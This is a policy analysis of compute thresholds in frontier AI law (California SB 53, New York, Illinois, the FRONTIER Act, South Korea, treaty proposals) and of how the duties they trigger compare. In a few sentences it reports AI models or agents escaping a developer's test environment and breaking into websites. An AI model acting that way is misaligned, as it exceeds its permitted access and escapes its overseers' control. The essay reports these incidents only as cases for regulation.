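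Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold, so SB 53 does not require transparency reports for them. Under the July version, a single Claude model above the threshold would have extended the requirement to all the others. Anthropic had supported the bill and may well publish similar reports voluntarily, but companies have no legal duty under SB 53 to do so for models below the threshold.

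The threshold also limits incident reporting. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models but only encourages them to report incidents involving smaller ones. This is consistent with Sam McCandlish's remark that the threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Even a break-in by a model above the threshold might go unreported if it harmed nobody physically, because SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

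The legislature also made the definition harder to change. The July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, starting by January 2027. He would have had to favour a simple definition that developers could apply before training and outsiders could verify. Heim and Koessler count these qualities among the advantages of training compute. He could not have extended the law to poorly funded developers or to those far behind the leaders without new legislation, even if he found that they created substantial catastrophic risk.

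The enacted version gives the California Department of Technology only an advisory role. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the department must recommend whether and how to update the three definitions, after consulting academics, companies, open-source developers and other governments. It can recommend criteria based on what models can do, as well as new numbers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the compute needed to train a model capable of catastrophic harm might fall as training became more efficient. Bommasani, Singer and their colleagues, whose working group Newsom had set up after the veto, had advised lawmakers to create ways to change both the thresholds and the metrics. The department's advisory role is a weak way to do this, since each change still needs a new bill and the governor's signature.

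### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled on a revenue test. The act defined a frontier model almost exactly as SB 1047 had, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also counted any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At Clark's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the main threshold.

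The act also covered only large developers, defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Anyone who had trained a model that met the first definition had already spent that much. A company that had only distilled a single model for $6 million had not, so the act did not cover it. The distillation test would therefore have brought in few additional companies. It mainly extended the duties to smaller models from companies that the act already covered.

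That would have closed part of the gap in SB 53. Developers often distil their best models into cheaper, faster versions, and some of these may be highly capable even though their training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. If any of the smaller Claude models were distilled from a larger one above the threshold, the original act would have covered them, provided they cost enough to train.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in 2026. New York now uses California's test of 10^26 operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large one, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul's stated reason was that the two states would give the industry a common benchmark. The new tests are also easier to apply. A company's accounts show its revenue, whereas a compute-cost test requires someone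 to choose a market price for chips, and regulators may struggle to tell whether one model learned from another's outputs. But the amendment removed the only provision in the three state laws that dealt with distillation.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. In early June 2026 the bill was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper, which noted that it was the only one of the three states' measures to require outside audits. By July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, treated it as an existing law whose audit rules had not yet taken effect. He describes the transparency provisions of the three laws as substantially identical. Virginia has also passed a law on independent auditing of AI, but it only directs state officials to study the idea.

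California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, which makes compliance easier for companies that operate in all three states. But a mistake in the definition affects every one of these laws. For example, a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below the compute threshold in each state.

### The two proposals in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but gave more weight to a developer's revenue than the states had. A frontier developer, the lower tier, needed more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and a large frontier developer needed more than $500 million. A laboratory with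 no revenue could therefore train a model of any size without becoming a frontier developer.

For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This makes errors in the federal definition more serious, because California can currently regulate a laboratory with no revenue, but under the draft that laboratory might have had no transparency duties under state or federal law. DLA Piper thought the draft could override all three state frontier laws, and Bullock expected courts to apply the preemption to other state laws as well. He considered the draft the best federal framework so far, chiefly because the Commerce Department can write and update detailed regulations far better than a state can, but he opposed passing it with such broad preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its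 release.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan, with four co-sponsors, introduced a narrower House bill on frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It removes the revenue test from the lowest tier and adds a spending test to the two higher tiers.

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Training compute | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No minimum | No minimum |
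| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

To enter a higher tier, a developer must meet both financial tests, counting its affiliates. The bill checks the totals on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could change tier mid-year. All frontier developers would have basic transparency and reporting duties, large ones would also need a safety framework and annual audits, and very large ones would face continuing assessment by licensed organisations.

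Spending means money paid or owed for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. It counts in full however the company treats it in its accounts, so a developer that buys $3 billion of chips cannot report a much smaller annual figure by spreading the cost over several years. Answering customers' questions is not on the list, so a company that uses the same data centre for that and for training could still dispute how much of the cost counts.

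The next table applies three sets of definitions to four invented developers. Each has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Developer | California (SB 53) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue; $3 billion spent on AI in three years | Frontier | Not covered | Frontier |
| Start-up with revenue of $300 million last year; $2 billion spent in three years | Frontier | Frontier | Large |
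| Software company with revenue of $2 billion a year; $600 million spent in three years | Large | Large | Frontier |
| Technology giant with revenue of $20 billion a year; $60 billion spent in three years | Large | Large | Very large |

The spending test moves the start-up up a tier and the software company down one, which makes sense if the aim is to find companies that invest heavily in frontier AI. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, gave roughly this reason in Representative Jay Obernolte's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), saying that tying coverage to investment in research and development would spare smaller innovators. But the laboratory with no revenue stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $60 billion, because it fails the revenue test. Requiring companies to meet only one of the two financial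 tests would fix this, but large companies that do little frontier work would then face the heavier duties too.

Every tier also depends on the compute threshold. A company could spend $60 billion on AI and still be outside the bill if it kept each model below 10^26 operations. Erin Houchin, another co-sponsor, argued for the bill in the same press release by citing an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. She appears to have meant the Hugging Face incident, and she called it exactly the kind of event that developers should have to disclose. The bill would require a report on any loss of control over a frontier model, with or without injuries. But it would not have covered this incident if the model was below 10^26 operations, as McCandlish's remark implies.

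Commerce could not correct this by regulation, because the bill allows an under secretary in the department to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not to lower them. The under secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations.

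This rule conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The under secretary must choose the levels that best separate developers who present catastrophic risk from those who do not, taking advances in algorithms and hardware into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but an under secretary who wanted to lower it at the first review would have to ask Congress for a new law. The one-way rule protects small companies from a regulator who wants to expand the law's scope, but the revenue and spending tests already provide much of that protection.

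The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day Obernolte introduced it, and lists no later action as of early September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have passed either chamber since, so the state definitions remain the only ones with legal force in the United States.

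## Thresholds in other countries and in proposed treaties

South Korea adopted the American figure of 10^26 operations as one of three conditions, all of which a system must meet before the safety duties apply. When its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government believed that no existing model met all three. Some proposals for international treaties are much stricter and would ban anyone from training a model above a compute limit.

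### South Korea's three conditions

Article 32 of the Act creates the safety duties, and the government's enforcement decree defines which systems they cover. According to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), the decree covers systems that have cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art AI technology, and threaten broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Officials considered the American standard and advances in AI technology when they chose the figure.

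Eichen's detailed guide to the law, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점*, describes it as a cumulative total. That is the only sensible reading, because a speed of 10^26 operations per second would require about 50 billion H100 chips.

The table applies three laws to three invented general-purpose models, each from a single developer.

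| Model | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the most capable; 8 × 10^25 operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model | Not covered |
| Among the most capable; 2 × 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier model | Covered if it threatens broad and serious harm |
| Overtaken by newer models; 2 × 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier model | Probably not covered |

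The extra conditions reduce false positives. An ageing model can drop out of the Korean rules once its technology is no longer state of the art, whereas the EU has no express procedure for this. But "state of the art" and "broad and serious" require judgement, so a company can argue on two more grounds that the duties don't apply to it.

The conditions do not reduce false negatives. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Article 32 does not cover them, however capable they are.

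*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported the government's view that no model in Korea or abroad qualified. It is unclear which condition officials thought the largest models failed to meet. They may have believed that none had reached 10^26, which would have been hard to check. Or they may have thought that none posed a broad enough threat, a view that became harder to defend after the agent break-ins later that year. The government does not appear to have published a newer count.

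Ten members of Korea's National Assembly introduced a bill on 3 August that would add another way to bring models under the Act (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, much as the European Commission can designate models below its threshold. The bill was one of nine amendments to the Act proposed in about six weeks, and it was still before the Assembly when 안 wrote.

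### Heavy duties and light penalties

A developer whose system meets all three conditions must manage the system's risks throughout its life. Under the science ministry's non-binding guidelines, the developer must document and update its risk assessments every quarter. Its risk assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The developer must send the ministry documentation of its safety measures within three months of determining that the system qualifies.

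The guidelines also call for developers to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, their initial response within seven days and the resolution within 15. New York will allow 72 hours for the first report. Korea defines incidents broadly. Eichen's examples include harmful outputs, exposure of personal data and loss of control over a system, whereas California counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

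The duties fall on the company that trained the system, but another company can become subject to them by modifying it substantially. One example in the guidelines is retraining at least a third of the parameters. The EU's one-third rule measures compute instead, so the two tests can produce very different results. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, even when it uses a tiny fraction of the original compute. Read literally, the Korean test would therefore cover a bank that fully fine-tuned a qualifying model on its own documents, while the European one would not.

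Foreign developers must comply if their systems affect users in Korea. They must also appoint a local representative to submit the results of their safety measures if they have at least 1 trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won in AI-service revenue, or a million daily users in Korea.

South Korea's fines are small. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it disobeys. That is at most 0.05 percent of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at the lowest 2026 prices. The EU's maximum fine for a provider is at least 700 times as large. An order to suspend a service would hurt a large company far more than the South Korean fine.

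Even these penalties are mostly on hold, because the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, which it may extend. Shin & Kim write that the ministry will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. They also write that the grace period covers corrective orders, but Eichen believes the ministry can still issue them.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation and favors oversight based on performance. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, considers the law toothless. This objection is compatible with ITIF's because it concerns the law's consequences rather than its choice of metric. It is also the more pressing of the two for now, since no known model is covered and enforcement is suspended.

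### The United Kingdom and Australia

The British government has declined to pass a separate AI law (진, 2026, *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯*). One worry is that such a law would only cut the country off from the most advanced models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists a non-statutory British code with "comparable benchmarks" to the European and American thresholds, but gives no figure. Even with a figure, a benchmark in a voluntary code would not create a legal duty.

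Australia plans a law for frontier AI companies that operate there. It would require independent assessments and incident reports and set up a dedicated regulator. The government announced the plan in November 2026, together with a review of how OpenAI had handled a break-in at a government website. The government had not yet decided which companies the law would cover or when it would start. If the law adopts a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, it could exclude models capable of similar break-ins.

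The main alternative to compute thresholds is to regulate AI by its use. South Korea's Act also does this, with rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy supply, medical devices, hiring and loans that apply however much compute the developer used. This approach works for problems such as a flawed loan-scoring system, but it cannot deal with a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

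### Compute limits in treaty proposals

The laws described so far allow developers to train models above the threshold, but several proposed treaties would prohibit it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international agreements on AI and identifies four that set specific compute limits, all published in 2025. No country has adopted any of them as a treaty.

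The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues. The other limits are in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Lower tier begins at (FLOP) | Consequence in the lower tier | Maximum processing speed (FLOP/s) |
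|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence | 10^20 |

Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence for training that uses 10^25 operations or more, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Scher's lower tier starts at 10^22 operations, a thousandth of that level. It would cover all eight small models that the European Commission examined when it set its indicator for general-purpose AI. Scher also proposes monitoring computing clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100 chips, a size that many university departments could own.

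The limits on speed can matter more than the limits on total compute. A cluster running at Miotti's maximum of 10^19 operations per second would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. In four months it could perform only about 10^26, so in practice the speed limit would stop most developers first. Aguirre's maximum is ten times higher and would allow 10^27 operations in about four months. The 2023 US order used that same speed as the threshold at which owners had to report their clusters.

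Scher and colleagues add a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. Without it, a developer could keep improving a model that was already above the main limit when the treaty began. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 10^23 operations would allow further training on about 41 billion tokens, compared with 15.6 trillion in its main training run.

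### Why the limits differ by a factor of a thousand

All these proposals aim to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, but they would stop development at different points. A limit of 10^27 is about 50 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and more than ten times that of most 2026 Claude models. It would let developers keep building models like today's and perhaps somewhat larger ones. A limit of 10^24 is a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated total, so it would forbid companies from retraining many existing models from scratch by the same methods. Read literally, it would also forbid the largest version of the protein model ESM3, which took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train.

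Better algorithms give a treaty's authors a reason to start low. If they have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, as research cited earlier found, a thousandfold improvement takes about seven and a half years:

log₂(1,000) × 9 months ≈ 90 months

By then, a developer could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^27 today. Someone who wants an agreement to last a decade without renegotiation would therefore choose a much lower limit than someone who expects the parties to revise it often.

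A lower limit would be harder to enforce, however, because many more people could break it and inspectors would have far more trouble finding them. On Clark's 2024 assumptions, a run of 10^27 operations costs about $690 million in chip time and would occupy 10,000 H100s for four years. A run of 10^24 costs about $700,000, and 100 H100s could complete it in five months. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility of that size fits in a 12-metre container.

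Heim and Koessler advise setting higher thresholds for stricter duties, but Scher and colleagues attach the strictest consequence to the lowest threshold. Their position is coherent if one accepts that a single model above the limit could cause a global catastrophe, because preventing that would justify losing many harmless models. Anyone who doubts that premise will think the limit mostly catches harmless models. The disagreement over where to set the threshold is largely about how dangerous the next models will be, so better measurements of training compute would not resolve it.

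### Whether countries could share one number

South Korea and the American states already share a threshold of 10^26, so the main gap among existing laws is with the EU, whose threshold is a tenth of that. The gap still matters because most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10^26. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect the gap to matter less each year, since training compute that grows fourfold annually increases tenfold in about 20 months.

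A common threshold would spare developers some legal work and let regulators compare the same group of models, but coverage would still vary between countries because the rules for counting operations differ. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data. The European method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the total there may be only 9 × 10^25. The model could therefore exceed a shared threshold of 10^26 under the European rules but not under California's. Korea's conditions on technology and risk would create further differences.

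Agreeing on the level would be harder. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, many capable models would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Lowering the other thresholds to 10^25 would cover those models, and the American revenue tests would still spare smaller companies the heaviest duties. Lowering them is the better option on the evidence from 2026, but France and Germany have pushed for a higher European threshold, and each American state would need a new law. South Korea could change its threshold more easily because the government can amend its decree without a new law.

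A treaty that prohibits training above a compute limit would need a common limit, because a country that could choose its own might set it too high to stop any training. Reporting and testing rules can work with different thresholds, and for these rules governments would gain more by agreeing first on how to count training compute than on a common threshold. A developer could then calculate one total for each model and send it to every regulator to compare with its own threshold.

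## Initial filter or final test: duties and proportionality

A compute threshold can serve as an initial filter or a final test. As an initial filter, it selects models for examination, and the results determine what the developer must do. As a final test, it settles a model's legal status regardless of what anyone later learns about the model. The choice matters most when a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, because the developer's duties then end or shrink only if the threshold is an initial filter.

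Regulators in other fields use thresholds both as initial filters and as final tests. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. Bommasani and colleagues cite the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. A toy above that limit fails, and its maker cannot argue that the toy is safe. A final test suits lead because the laboratory measures the toxic substance itself, whereas training compute is only indirectly related to any harm.

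### Where three laws fall between the two

| | 2023 US order | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of crossing | Reports to the government | Evaluation, risk reduction, security and reports | Publication and incident reports, with more for large developers |
| Can a developer escape by showing the model is harmless? | No | Yes, if the Commission agrees | No |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Only by changing the threshold | Yes | No |
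| What decides the safeguards? | The developer | The developer's risk tiers, supervised by the AI Office | A large developer's own framework |

The US order was a filter with no second stage. It required companies to report the information an examination would need but gave officials no power to act on it. Heim and Koessler still thought the order would push companies to test and protect their models, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

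The EU Act comes closest to a true filter, because the Commission can release a model from the systemic-risk duties or apply them to another. Heim and Koessler worried that the Act seemed to require risk reduction and security based on compute alone, and suggested that the code of practice make those measures depend on evaluation results. The final code largely does so. Compute determines which companies must assess their models, and most of their other duties depend on the results. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code define tiers of systemic risk, describe the safeguards each tier needs, and must strengthen their safeguards if they find a model's risk unacceptable.

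SB 53 sets a final test of who is covered, but it also has a second stage, which the developer runs. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test against them and apply safeguards based on the results. A large developer whose model proves harmless may need few safeguards, but it must still publish its framework and its reports.

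### Why compute should only filter

Because training compute is convenient but tracks risk poorly, Heim and Koessler would use it only to identify models worth examining, and would base the required safeguards on capability thresholds. Some precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft during training, are needed before test results are available. Heim and Koessler accept these as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

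They think fixed duties can be justified without a second stage only if the threshold is so high that it affects just a handful of rich companies. Their example is a rule requiring the largest compute providers to check who their customers are.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of compute. They conclude that lawmakers should not use it alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as a filter that takes little effort to apply. They argue that a threshold should match the purpose of the duty it triggers, so a law against the misuse of dangerous capabilities would ideally base its threshold on evaluation results. The California legislature cited their principles in SB 53, but the law still defines frontier developers by compute alone.

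### The case for a final test

A final test gives developers legal certainty. A company planning a training run knows whether SB 53 will apply, whereas under an initial filter it knows only that someone will examine the model. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers can prepare better if they learn early that a law covers them. Some duties, such as those about training data, are also hard to meet if a developer learns only after release that they apply.

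Leaving the second stage to the company also makes compliance hard to check. Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier AI rules in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered. Many published nothing, and outsiders could not tell which of those were exempt and which were breaking the law.

Examining models is also expensive. The Future Society, a think tank that favoured strict rules, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) that the extra evaluations for a model trained with 10^25 operations would cost about €620,000. At that price, evaluating all 165 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 would cost about €100 million. Having no filter would cost far more. Transformer warned of thousands of evaluations in that case, and every thousand would cost about €460 million even at The Future Society's lower estimate for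 a model trained with 10^24 operations.

Government staff then have to read the results. When enforcement began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, or fewer than one for every four forecast models. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter wanted 200 people working on the Act as a whole. They also complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, because its staff were always meeting urgent deadlines.

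California avoids most of this expense because no state official has to judge whether a model is dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that the state's emergency office might need a few million dollars a year to handle reports under SB 53, with smaller sums for other departments.

These objections are convincing when the duties are light. A smaller frontier developer's transparency report under SB 53 contains seven basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A hearing on whether the model should be exempt would cost more than writing the report. The EU's duties are heavy enough to make an exemption procedure worthwhile, but if it were slow or understaffed, developers would have to comply as if the threshold were a final test, without knowing whether they would later be exempted.

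### What the EU and California require

| Duty | EU: systemic-risk provider | California: large frontier developer | California: other frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Standardised, state-of-the-art tests, including adversarial testing | Tests described in its own framework | None |
| Risk management | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write, publish and follow a framework | None |
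| Security | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Describe and follow its own practices for unreleased weights | None |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Publication | Summary of training content | Framework and transparency reports, with risk assessments | Transparency reports with basic facts |
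| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None in the act's penalty provision |

The EU Act and SB 53 differ mainly in who sets the standard. The EU Act requires tests that reflect the state of the art, in the wording reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, so a provider can break the law by testing badly. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk and to follow that explanation, but prescribes no particular standard. Because companies can be penalized for breaking their own commitments, they have a reason to make few of them and word them vaguely.

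Publicity is supposed to counteract this. Anyone can read a framework published under California's law and compare it with a competitor's. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code report their framework and safety measures to the AI Office, which has more power to object than members of the public do but may have less time to review the documents.

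The timing differs too. Signatories of the EU code must assess a model throughout its life. They run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can include amounts of training compute, and a full assessment before release. California mostly requires reports when a model is released, but large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This requirement covers unreleased models if their training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

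EU penalties can be far larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million, 600 times the largest single penalty in California. The EU's fixed maximum of €15 million applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30 percent of its turnover. California's penalty provision applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that crosses the compute threshold has legal duties but faces no civil penalty under that provision for ignoring them, although its employees can sue if it retaliates against whistleblowers.

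The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct violations.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate for Europe comes from The Future Society, which calculated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for foundation models. For a model trained with 10^25 operations it comes to about €980,000:

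- about €483,000 for internal evaluations, by five extra staff working for four months at San Francisco salaries
- about €138,000 for external evaluations
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

At 10^26 operations the total rises to €1.41 million. The Future Society called such costs negligible because they were a tiny share of the total investment in a model. But that investment included buying all the chips, which a company can reuse for later models. The table compares the same costs with the cost of the training computation alone, at an exchange rate of $1.10 to the euro.

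| Compliance cost as a share of | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment, including chips (The Future Society) | 0.42% | 0.07% |
| Training computation at Clark's 2024 prices | about 15% | about 2% |
| Training computation at 2026 contract prices | 20–26% | 3–4% |

The true burden is somewhere between these extremes, because the computation figures leave out researchers' salaries and failed experiments. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Compliance would take 2 to 5 percent of a budget of €20 million to €50 million. A company would notice that expense but would rarely cancel a model because of it.

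The Future Society's figures could easily be too low for the final law. It assumed that companies already had their own testing teams, and it included no costs for better security or a delayed release. Under the code, assessment should also continue after release. A permanent team of five at the same salaries would cost about €1.45 million a year, though it could work on several models.

American estimates are lower, as expected given the lighter duties. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how long a frontier company would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants, 2,810 hours would cost about $416,000, or 0.6 percent of Clark's estimate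 for a run of 10^26 operations. These figures are weak evidence of what the enacted law will cost, because they are language models' guesses about a bill that still required outside audits.

The reporting rule proposed under the 2023 US order drew similar disputes. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three trade groups thought the official estimate of about 330 hours per company was far too low. The highest cost forecast it cites, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, was up to $815,500 a year, only 1.2 percent of Clark's estimate.

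These are all forecasts, and no developer appears to have published what it has spent on complying with either law. Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the additional cost for them is even smaller, but a newcomer would have to build those practices from scratch.

### The innovation objection

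The objection is that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small companies most. The Future Society's own figures support this. A model trained with 10^26 operations uses a hundred times as much compute as one trained with 10^24, but its compliance costs are only about 70 percent higher. As a share of total investment, compliance costs are 19 times as high for the smaller model.

European companies also complain that the duties apply to them at an earlier stage of business than they did to OpenAI. OpenAI passed 10^25 operations with GPT-4 in 2023, more than two years before the EU's duties applied, and had time to build a large business first. A European company that reaches the same level in 2026 must meet the duties from its first such model, perhaps before it has much revenue and when its model is no longer near the frontier. This is a better argument than the general one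 about red tape, because the Act's stated target is the most advanced models.

Regulators could help a small company just above 10^25 by varying the duties with the developer's size. The usual reply to the objection, that testing every model would be much harder on start-ups, only answers the case for abolishing thresholds. California's revenue test already varies the duties, requiring smaller frontier developers to do little more than publish a web page and report serious incidents. The EU code says that simplified compliance should be possible for small and medium-sized companies and suggests exempting some from certain reporting commitments. If the AI Office applies this generously, it would answer most of the objection without raising the threshold.

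Industry groups that opposed SB 53 objected to its lighter duties for small companies, arguing that a small developer can also build a dangerous model and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. Adding duties for small companies would address this objection but strengthen complaints about the burden on them, so lawmakers cannot fully satisfy both.

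There is little evidence yet on who is right. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the French developer Mistral said it would follow the EU code, while Meta declined and said Europe was heading down the wrong path. Mistral's decision suggests that it found the duties bearable, or at least preferable to proving compliance another way, but it doesn't show how many companies never tried to train a large model.

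California's first official reports will not settle the question either. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that the state will begin publishing anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents and whistleblower reports by January 2027. These summaries will not record compliance costs or abandoned projects. A proper test would compare how many companies train models just above and well below each threshold before and after the duties began, but developers' secrecy about compute makes that difficult.

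### The open-source objection

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see who uses the model, correct a flaw in copies that others have downloaded, or stop someone from removing the safeguards. Critics argue that such developers therefore cannot meet duties designed for companies that run their own models.

*The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (Hogan Lovells, 2024) shows in a table that free and open-source models are exempt from two of the Act's documentation duties. The compliance website SAIG notes that the exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. An open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would qualify for the exemption. If its developer continued training to 1.1 × 10^25, the developer would lose the exemption and acquire the systemic-risk duties at the same time, unless it successfully contested the presumption that the model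 poses systemic risk.

Some of those duties fit open models badly. Securing weights against theft is pointless after the developer has published them. Tracking incidents is difficult when strangers run the model on their own machines. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments may need other ways to monitor the market for open models, because their developers often lack information about how people use them.

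SB 53 handles this better. Its security provision covers only unreleased weights, and the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it. But the industry groups wanted the law to state clearly that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, and the final text has no such general statement. It excludes harm involving a model and other software only if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

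The best reply to the objection is that open developers keep complete control of a model until they release it. Before then, they can test it, including versions with the safeguards removed, and decide whether to publish it. Since they can't take it back after release, they have more reason to test it beforehand than developers of closed models do. The pre-release duties should therefore apply in full, while the later ones should require only what a developer can reasonably find out and do.

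This could still prevent some open releases. If tests showed that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon and that cheap fine-tuning removed every safeguard, its developer could hardly call the risk acceptable under the EU code. Researchers and small companies would lose a free model, which is a real drawback. But the decision would depend on the test results, and compute would have been used only to select the model for testing.

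It is unclear whether the EU's duties have stopped any open release. Meta's refusal to sign the code is weak evidence that they have, because a company can comply without signing and Meta's stated complaint was about Europe's approach to AI in general. The Commission does not appear to have taken formal action against a developer of open models, so nobody yet knows how much monitoring it will expect after a model's weights are public.

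## Setting the level and keeping it current

A law's cost to developers and regulators depends on how many companies it covers, and a fixed compute threshold covers more of them every year. Lawmakers therefore have to decide where to set the threshold and who may change it later.

### Choosing a level

A regulator can start setting the threshold from the number of developers it can supervise. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed 5 to 15 providers. Erben and colleagues advised aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations, because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

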